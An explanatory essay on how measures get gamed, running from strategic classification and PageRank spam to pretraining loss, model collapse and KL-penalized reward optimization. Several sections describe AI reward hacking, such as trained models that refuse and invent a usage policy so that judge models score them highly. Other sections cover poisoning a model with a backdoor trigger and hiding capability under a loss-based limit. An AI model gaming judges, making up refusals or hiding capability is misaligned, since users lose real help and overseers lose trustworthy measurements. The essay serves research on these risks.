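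It is hard to learn which features cause an outcome and which merely accompany it. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt showed in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that designing incentives for real improvement requires solving this causal inference problem. Roughly, a general method for finding rules that make people improve could also be used to identify causes, so finding such rules must be at least as hard as finding causes. Past data often aren't enough to do this. Records of calls and incomes may look the same whether making calls raises people's incomes or higher incomes let people make more calls, but rewarding calls would help people only in the first case.

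### Signals that are costly to fake

A measure can also work without improving anyone, if gaming it takes too much effort for the people it is meant to screen out. The economist Michael Spence made this argument about education in 1973. Suppose a certificate teaches nothing useful, and an able worker would do the work to earn it for 60, but a less able one would need 120. If employers pay an extra 100 to workers who have it, only the able workers will get it, so the certificate identifies them correctly. Frankel and Kartik note that under a condition of this kind, where high results take less effort for the people who deserve them, the scorer can judge everyone correctly and gains nothing by committing to underuse the data.

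But the signal depends on the size of the extra pay. If it rises to 150, everyone gets the certificate, and employers can no longer use it to tell workers apart. They would have to demand a harder one.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows how to set such a bar for forecasters who are paid both for accuracy and for getting projects approved. Suppose a forecaster who believes a project's chance of success is *p* but reports *r* loses (*r* − *p*)² in expected pay, and approval is worth 0.04. The decision-maker wants to approve projects with a chance above 0.6. If the bar is at 0.6, a forecaster who believes 0.5 will exaggerate, because doing so costs only 0.01. If the bar is at 0.8, only forecasters who believe more than 0.6 gain by exaggerating. Many reports are then false, but the decision-maker approves the right projects. As with the certificate, the decision-maker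 has to know what approval is worth.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because it is a handicap. Alan Grafen showed mathematically in 1990 that such signals can stay reliable if growing a bigger tail harms a weak bird more than a strong one, which is essentially Spence's condition. However, peacocks don't have to know what peahens prefer or calculate whether a tail is worth growing, because natural selection removes the birds for which it isn't. Peahens also can't commit to a rule in advance, as a college might, and their preferences evolve along with the tails.

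Signals that are easy to produce get faked in nature too. Many harmless hoverflies have stripes like a wasp's, yet predators can still benefit from avoiding striped insects if enough of them sting. So a signal can remain useful even when it is sometimes faked, as long as fakes don't become too common.

### What carries over to a model in training

A language model in training is more like the peacock than the student, because it does not need to know the scoring rule or weigh the drawbacks of gaming it. After many updates, it can still behave much as if it had known the rule all along. The nearest equivalent to a deterrent is how hard it is for training to produce and strengthen a particular way of raising the score.

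Hennessy and Goodhart's correction matters little here. If training compares answers with one another, adding the same bonus to every answer makes no difference. The damage comes from some answers' scores being easier to inflate than others, which is closer to Frankel and Kartik's problem. Their remedy of giving less weight to features that are easy to game still applies. Developers may find it easier to stick to than a college would, because they can freeze a reward's weights even when new data seem to favor different ones.

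Choosing the weights is harder, because nobody knows how difficult each feature is to game. Developers could imitate the Kenyan experiment by rewarding one feature at a time and watching how quickly the model changes. Even rough estimates might help. In a simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, a standard formula had an average squared error of 3,961 once people gamed it, while a robust formula built with the correct difficulties had an error of 1.9. With difficulty estimates that were twice the true values and left out interactions between features, the robust formula's error was still only 10.8.

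But those estimates covered a fixed list of behaviors, and training may raise the score in ways that aren't on the list. The estimates also go out of date if a more capable model can game the measure more easily. In Frankel and Kartik's worked case, making the feature ten times as easy to manipulate lowers the best weight from 0.59 to 0.16 and raises the error from 0.29 to 0.77. Making it a hundred times as easy lowers the weight to 0.04 and raises the error to 0.95, barely better than ignoring the feature. If gaming keeps getting easier, the measure eventually becomes almost useless even with the best weight.

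Costly signals don't obviously solve this, because they work only if faking the signal is penalized more than sending it honestly. Developers often penalize a model during training for KL divergence from the base model, but the penalty is the same for a given divergence whether the answers improved or only their scores did.

The causal approach is more promising, because it doesn't require gaming to be difficult. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the choice between gaming and honest work depends on how much each raises the score for the same effort. If a student became twice as good at studying, cheating and copying, studying would still raise the score most under equal weights. So a more capable model won't necessarily game more, as long as its honest skills improve at least as fast as its ability to game. That condition is least likely to hold on tasks the model can't yet do at all, because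 honest effort doesn't raise the score there and any trick that does is a better option.

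## Does a body of existing text stay a sound standard once AI is trained on it?

Most written text has an outside origin, because its authors weren't thinking about AI training. It is also independent if no one can still change it. A frozen corpus is a fixed collection of text, such as a copy of Wikipedia saved in 2021. A living corpus keeps growing. The web is the main example, and people who stand to gain from what it contains can add to it. Search engines faced this problem long before language models did.

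### What happened to web links

In *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues at Stanford proposed ranking web pages by the links that point to them. They presented this as a way to measure human interest and attention "objectively and mechanically". A link counts as a vote, and votes from highly ranked pages count for more. This was a reasonable measure at the time because people mostly linked to pages they thought worth reading.

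Page and Brin's paper described only personalized versions of the ranking as "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". To rank highly, a page would need links from an important page or from many unimportant ones. Someone could buy links, but Page and Brin thought the expense would keep this under control.

PageRank imagines a reader who clicks links at random 85 percent of the time and otherwise jumps to a new page. In the ordinary version, the jump can land anywhere on the web. On a scale where the average page has a rank of about 1,

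rank of a page = 0.15 + 0.85 × (the sum, over all pages that link to it, of each page's rank divided by its number of links)

In PageRank, a page that nobody links to has a rank of 0.15. If a shop owner creates 1,000 such pages, each with a single link to the shop, the shop's rank rises by 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 127.5. In a personalized version, the reader jumps only to pages they already trust, so the 1,000 empty pages have no rank to pass on. The shop owner then has to persuade or pay real sites to link to the shop.

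Many businesses were willing to pay. *Ranking Billions of Web Pages Using Diodes* describes how specialists in search rankings developed a range of spam techniques, with millions of dollars at stake. In 2002 a company called SearchKing started selling links on highly ranked sites. Google lowered SearchKing's rank, and SearchKing sued and lost. Other spammers used software to post links in blog comments, so in 2005 the big search engines introduced "nofollow", a tag for links they should not count.

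In 2011 the *New York Times* reported that more than 2,000 pages, many unrelated to clothes, linked to the department store J. C. Penney with phrases such as "casual dresses". The store had come first in Google's results for "dresses" and "bedding" for months. It denied arranging the links. Google demoted it by hand, and in one search for luggage it fell from first place to 71st within two hours. The following year Google began to penalize link schemes automatically.

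Page and Brin were right that manipulation would cost money, but a top ranking was worth more than the links cost. Spence's certificate has the same weakness, since it stops separating more productive workers from less productive ones once the extra pay it brings is high enough. Links remained useful only because search engines constantly policed them and combined them with other evidence.

### Why prediction loss is hard to game

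Nobody can add a paid link to a saved copy of the web. Frozen text has a second advantage, which comes from how developers score base models on it.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The scorer takes the probability it gave to "chocolate", computes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over all the words in the text. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. (Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

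Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of *q*, its average loss is

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *q* is 0.7. The table compares it with a simpler score, the average probability the model gave the correct word, where higher is better.

| Stated chance of "yes" | Loss (lower is better) | Simple score (higher is better) |
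|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.70 |

A model gets its best simple score by exaggerating its probabilities to the point of certainty, but exaggeration worsens its logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The logarithmic loss exceeds its minimum of 0.611 by the KL divergence between the real probabilities and the stated ones, so a model can reach the minimum only by getting the probabilities right.

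Training on existing text also leaves less room for selection. The corpus supplies both the question and the answer, so the model can't steer toward passages that are easy to score well on, as it can in reward training, where it writes its own answers.

If the training data included the test passages, the model can recite them instead of predicting them, which is the same problem as leaked test questions. A low loss also shows only that a model predicts text well, not that it does what people want. The base model that continued a question about the president with deadlines for a gambling law met this standard without answering the question.

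### OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use this number to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it holds out from training.

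In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the 13 published models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

Memorized code seems unlikely to explain the change. The loss for models of the GPT-4o generation was about 0.9. If a model had memorized 2.5 percent of the test set perfectly, its loss would fall by about 0.022, which equals a year of progress at the old rate. A small leak could therefore have distorted the early part of the record. But producing a year of progress at the new rate would require memorizing about 17 percent of the test set, which seems unlikely for private code that OpenAI was deliberately holding out.

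Changes in how models split text into tokens could also cause errors. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that splits it into 90 tokens has an average of 1.00. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it didn't, the chart could understate progress in that period and make the later acceleration look sharper. The post also notes that the test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact.

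The acceleration may also be real but temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the measure is working properly, but extrapolating from it would be a mistake.

The gap between loss and usefulness is much larger than any of these errors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general capability score:

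| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss differ by 22 points in score, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below two of them. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

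### The same number as a speed limit

Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A developer near the limit would then want its loss to look worse than it is, rather than better, and the logarithmic score does not protect against that.

In the example with "yes" and "no", a developer whose model has learned the correct 70 percent could adjust it to state 90 percent. The loss would rise from 0.611 to 0.765, and the developer could easily undo the change later. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might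 miss subtler ones, and it may be unclear what counts as cheating if a developer changes its training objective for other reasons. Larsen and colleagues would want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

A cap on loss would restrain only part of AI development, even if the loss were measured honestly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models with the same loss, capability scores rose over time about half as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall (52 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent). If that carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because labs would have an incentive to get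 more out of reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first step that others could amend. That seems reasonable, but the limit would need continual policing, much as web links did. The text is fixed in both uses, which differ in whether developers want a low number or a high one.

### How much of the web do machines write?

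A frozen corpus also goes out of date. A model trained only on text from 2021 has no information about events in 2026, so developers keep collecting new text, and more and more of it comes from other models.

Estimates of how much online text is AI-generated depend heavily on what counts as AI-generated. In 2025 Graphite, a search marketing company, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. The share classed as mostly AI-generated rose quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, reached about half by late 2024 and then leveled off. Ahrefs, another marketing company, examined 900,000 new web pages from April 2025 and found some AI-generated text on 74 percent of them, but only 2.5 percent appeared to be entirely AI-generated.

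Both numbers rely on detectors that make mistakes and are of little use on text that a person drafted and a model polished. A fair estimate is that roughly half of new articles in the first half of 2025 were machine-written. The share of what people read may be lower, since Graphite also found that humans wrote most of the articles that rank well on Google.

The logarithmic score does not correct for machine-written text in a corpus, because it rewards a model for matching whatever the corpus contains. If machines wrote half the text, the best possible score goes to a model that imitates machine writing half the time.

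People who study human language have already faced this problem. Robyn Speer maintained wordfreq, a free database of how often people use each word in more than 40 languages, built from sources such as Wikipedia, film subtitles, news and social media. In September 2024 Speer announced that it would receive no more updates, mainly because "generative AI has polluted the data". Speer's example was "delve", which ChatGPT used so often that the word became more common in the data overall. Twitter and Reddit had also stopped providing free access to their text.

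Wordfreq's existing counts, which run to about 2021, are as accurate as ever for the language of that time. What Speer lost was the ability to tell whether a later change in the counts came from people or from models. (It can be both, if people pick up words from chatbots.)

### Does training on model output ruin later models?

If models learn from the web and then fill it with their own text, errors could build up from one generation to the next. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) worsened from about 20 to 28. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt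 about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare features of the text disappear first. If a word makes up one in every 1,000 words on average, a model generating 1,000 words has a 37 percent chance of never using it (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). If the next model learns its word frequencies only from that text, neither it nor its successors can produce the word again, and each generation can lose more words in the same way.

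This depends on throwing the original data away, which no developer has an obvious reason to do. Even in Shumailov's experiments, keeping a random 10 percent of the original text reduced the damage to a minor loss of quality. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied the more realistic case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by adding each generation's output to all the earlier data. For linear regression, they proved that the error then stays bounded. If each generation replaces the data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first model. If the data accumulate, it is at most

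1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first model's error, no matter how many generations follow. The reason is that the newest data make up a shrinking share of the total. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in one case and 1.55 times in the other. Experiments with language models, image models and models of molecules showed the same contrast.

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues presented a theory in which even a small fixed share of synthetic data can mean that collecting more data eventually stops helping. This is compatible with the result above, because an error can stay bounded without shrinking toward zero. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the dispute is likewise between results that only seem to conflict, and counted eight different definitions of "model collapse" in the literature.

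The best large-scale evidence is mixed. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of data for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). At large data sizes, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text showed no sign of causing collapse, but training on textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch caused some of the predicted damage. The study covered one round of training on synthetic data, so it can't rule out slower effects over many generations.

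A general collapse of AI models therefore looks unlikely as long as developers keep their old data and choose their new data with some care. This doesn't help wordfreq, however, because nobody can use text from 2021 to find out how people write now.

### Text about AI as a self-fulfilling prediction

The web also contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about AI systems that deceive or attack people. A model trained to predict such text might learn that this is how an AI behaves, and then behave that way when someone asks it to play an AI assistant. Writing about AI misbehavior would then be performative in MacKenzie's Barnesian sense, because it would make AI systems more like its description of them.

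Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied how much the training text contained about AI and what it said. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI has to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful or deceptive one:

| Training text | Misaligned choices |
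|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% |
| Extra synthetic documents about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Extra synthetic documents about AI behaving well | 9% |

Further training to make the models into assistants shrank these differences but didn't remove them.

This is good evidence of the effect because the researchers controlled the training text. But the results don't support blaming science fiction or AI safety researchers for most bad behavior. The models still made the misaligned choice 31 percent of the time when the researchers filtered out discussion of AI, and extra stories about bad AI added only six percentage points to the ordinary rate. The favorable documents had by far the largest effect. The models were also small by current standards, and choosing between written options is a weak test of what a capable AI agent would do with real tasks and tools.

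### Planting text for models to find

If favorable documents can improve a model's behavior, other people can plant text for their own purposes. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Russian claims in many languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Because the sites have few human readers, some researchers suspect the articles are meant to influence AI models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time.

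In a later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots about claims of this kind and found that only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, a much lower rate. About 8 percent cited the network's sites, mostly when better sources had published little on the question. The rates probably differ mainly because the studies asked different questions. Neither study shows that the planted text changed a model's weights, because chatbots that search the web can pick up such claims while answering rather than from training.

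A controlled experiment shows that planting documents in a model's training text can change its behavior. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included malicious documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Gibberish is a harmless result, and a subtler change might take more documents. But anyone can publish 250 web pages, and a copy of the web saved afterward would include them.

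## How far can training move from a model of human text before that model stops being a guide?

A base model summarizes how people have written. In reward training, developers reward high-scoring answers, but they often also use the base model as a second standard by penalizing answers it would have been unlikely to give.

### Reward minus a penalty

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is the same whether the reward comes from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks answers. Training tries to maximize

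average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The starting model is usually a base model that has had some fine-tuning on example answers. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the trained model's answers and measured in nats. If the trained model always gives the same answer, and the starting model gave that answer with a probability of one in 1,000, the model has moved ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

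The best model under this objective reweights the starting model's probabilities exponentially by reward, as in the earlier example of three answers, with β in place of λ. If an odd answer starts at 0.1 percent and earns 5 points more than each of the others, its probability rises to 1.2 percent when β is 2 and to 96 percent when β is 0.5. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this reweighting as updating on evidence, with the starting model as the prior. The penalty is finite for any answer the starting model could give, so a large enough reward can always outweigh it.

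According to Kwa and colleagues, the penalty is used because a reward model learns from ratings of fairly ordinary answers, so its errors should be small on similar answers. Leeper and Zha's modest policy interventions rely on the same hope, that an old model remains a good guide if conditions stay close to those it describes.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans people would make, weighted by how likely people are to make each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

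This limits even harms that the score leaves out. Let γ(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution and *c*(*a*) the harm it does, which is zero or more. Keeping only the top fraction *q* multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/*q*. Therefore

expected harm ≤ the sum, over all actions, of (γ(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × the trusted distribution's expected harm

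With *q* = 0.1, expected harm is at most ten times what it would be under the trusted distribution. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans people make does $1 million of damage and the rest do none, so the average damage is $1,000 per plan. If the harmful plans score in the top tenth, the quantilizer picks one of them 1 time in 100, and the average rises to $10,000. A system that always takes the highest-scoring plan might pick a harmful one every time.

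This works even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee scores higher. To keep the guarantee for every possible pattern of harm, a strategy can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so it scores highest by raising the probability of the top-scoring actions to that limit. Best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, has a similar guarantee. Each answer has *n* chances to be drawn, so expected harm is at most *n* times the original.

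A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 scores, on average, only as well as the best tenth of the trusted distribution. If scores are normally distributed, that is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing from the top hundredth raises the average to 2.7 standard deviations and the limit on harm to 100 times the trusted distribution's harm. Reaching 4.9 requires choosing from the top millionth, where the guarantee is almost useless unless the trusted distribution is extraordinarily safe.

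The guarantee also assumes that harmful actions are rare in the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues that people may forget to mention some failures when they write a reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Repeated decisions are a harder problem. If a disaster takes three steps in a row, each of which people take one time in 100, it happens once in a million tries. A quantilizer that makes each choice separately with *q* = 0.1 could take each step one time in ten, making the disaster 1,000 times as likely.

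### The over-optimization curves of 2022

Reward models lack the guarantee that quantilizers have, but there is more experimental evidence about them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well a language model meets the goal as training moves it away from its starting point. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

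The gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α and β are fitted numbers, and this β is not the penalty weight. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, which is good evidence that the formula is more than a convenient fit.

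Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Ordinary noise alone wouldn't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to what Manheim and Garrabrant call the extremal effect, in which answers move outside the range the proxy was trained on.

In these experiments, the KL penalty made training settle at a smaller distance but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so stopping early would have worked just as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method isn't necessarily safe for another.

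The gold model stood in for people's judgments, so the experiments left out any gap between those judgments and what people actually want. The experiments also left out deliberate manipulation of the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to attempt this, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### Do current models follow the same pattern?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. Some gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.

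Training against the judges that didn't reason produced the old pattern, with the gold score rising and then falling. Training against the reasoning judges produced very high gold scores, which would count as success in the 2022 design. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the trained models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and then add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. This tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. A Llama model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time on the benchmark's creative writing questions.

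The 2022 experiments could not detect this gap, because here the gold standard itself failed. A curve that never turns down may mean that the proxy is good, or that the proxy and the gold judge share a weakness. Before this training, the two kinds of judge had agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed test set, so that test gave no warning either. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty and saw no benefit.

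Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Their theory assumes that answers' true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A model that moves *K* nats from its starting point can then gain at most σ√(2*K*). The amount of data sets a second limit, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of 2*M* random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln 2*M*) above average. Moving much further than ln *M* nats therefore risks over-optimization without adding real gain, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

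Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward and one based on ln *M* explained 99.0 percent, a difference too small to favor either with much confidence. A straight line in *M* explained only 57 percent, so more data clearly helps less and less. They used no human labels. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model to write new ones, so actual training may find errors that their method could not.

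*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports similar declines even for methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained this way over-optimized less than one with 1 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The proxy's accuracy on the best answers matters most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculated that when a proxy is wrong only about high-quality answers, results look acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapse as the divergence grows. A proxy that ranks the best answers correctly is enough to guide training, even if it is poor at telling bad answers apart.

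Some developers have dropped the penalty, mostly when training models to reason with rewards from programs that check answers. DeepSeek-R1's training still included it, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The French company Mistral removed it because the model "diverges substantially regardless" and calculating the penalty uses extra computing power, according to *Magistral* (2025). Dropping it makes some sense, since a reliable checker leaves fewer errors to guard against. But the penalty also preserves abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In *APO* (2025), a model that works with images and text learned to reason faster without the penalty but did worse on general benchmarks.

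### Small divergences that permit large changes

A KL limit is useful only if a model with a small KL divergence from its starting point still behaves much as it did before. Kwa and colleagues proved that this assumption can fail badly when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, and the error is independent of the goal. Suppose the trained model behaves just like the base model, except that 1 percent of the time it picks an answer with an error above 1,000. Those errors average 1,500, so the average score rises by about 15, for a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead picks an answer with an error above 1 million once in 10,000 times, the score rises by about 150 and the divergence falls to 0.003. The model gets no better at the goal in either case. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation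 of 1, a divergence of 0.15 could raise the average by at most 0.55.

This failure looks avoidable. The base model has a one in 10¹⁸ chance of giving an answer with an error above 1 million, so training that learns from sampled answers is unlikely to encounter one. Developers can also cap the reward. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that one real reward model scored highly. Making a model produce the best text they found 1 percent of the time would have moved it 13 nats and raised its average reward by only about 0.02.

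Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result for light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal also holds when developers gradually weaken the penalty. But the falling gold scores from 2022 suggest that errors depend on the goal. If they do, the penalty guarantees little, even when the errors are light-tailed.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, about the base model instead of the reward. A base model only estimates what people would do, and in an unfamiliar situation a careful estimate has to leave some probability for actions people would never take. Reward training can amplify that probability. If the base model gives such an action a one-in-1,000 chance, a trained model that always takes it has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the base model, even though its divergence from the people themselves would be infinite.

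They proved a stronger result for an idealized predictor that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on shorter ones. One explanation of human behavior is "people act as they have so far". Another is "people act as they have so far until some new event *E*, and then do whatever maximizes the reward". Both fit the data equally well until *E* happens. If the second takes 20 more bits to write down, it gets about a millionth of the weight of the first. A trained system can then follow the second explanation for the rest of its existence while diverging from the predictor by a total of about 14 nats. More data about people doesn't help unless it covers the new event, and simple new events keep happening.

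Because real language models are not ideal predictors, Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with one, Mixtral. The trained model played a teacher chatting with a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. With divergence from the base model strictly limited to 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Starting the silence used much of the 20 nats, but continuing it added almost nothing, because the base model gives a high probability to silence once a conversation has gone silent. GPT-3.5 chose the base model's conversations over the trained model's 89 percent of the time.

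A limit of 10 nats gave a milder version of the same behavior. Since *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000, the base model must have assigned such conversations a far higher probability than they likely have among real teachers. The reward was crude, and silence is far less harmful than the catastrophic strategies that worry Cohen and colleagues. Still, the experiment supports their central point that a simple, inhuman habit can add little KL divergence. It also shows why a developer should look at the total divergence over a conversation, since the average per word can be tiny.

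The proposed remedy is a more cautious base model. It would keep a set of plausible models of human behavior and give each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If even one of them gives an action zero probability, the system can't take it. When the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the set includes the true model, a system that stays close to the cautious model is guaranteed to stay at least as close to how people actually behave. But nobody knows how to build the cautious model efficiently, and a system that avoids everything people might never do may also miss strategies better than any person's.

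### Measuring the distance differently

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the ordinary base policy but changes how distance from it is measured, partly by replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence (χ²). χ² averages the ratio of new to old probability, minus 1, instead of the ratio's logarithm. Always giving an answer that used to have a one-in-1,000 chance then counts as a distance of 999 instead of 6.9. In the heavy-tailed example, the two policies with KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.003 have χ² divergences of about 100,000 and 10 billion.

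The second change is to compare how often each policy ends up in each situation, as well as what it does there. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy looked close to it when only their actions were compared. But the small differences added up until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. Including situations in the comparison makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but it does for AI agents that take many steps.

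With these changes, Laidlaw and colleagues could prove a lower limit on the true reward. Let *r* now be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Measuring each gain over the base policy in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 ≈ 0.38. If χ² is 9, the lower bound falls to −0.38, so the true reward may have fallen.

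The formula also shows how hard a quantilizer can safely select in a one-step task. Choosing from the top fraction *q* gives a χ² of 1/*q* − 1. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the true reward is certain to improve when the correlation is above these levels:

| Choosing from the top | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| Half | 0.60 |
| Tenth | 0.81 |
| Hundredth | 0.96 |
| Millionth | 0.99999 |

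A lower correlation may still be fine in practice, because the formula allows for the worst possible errors.

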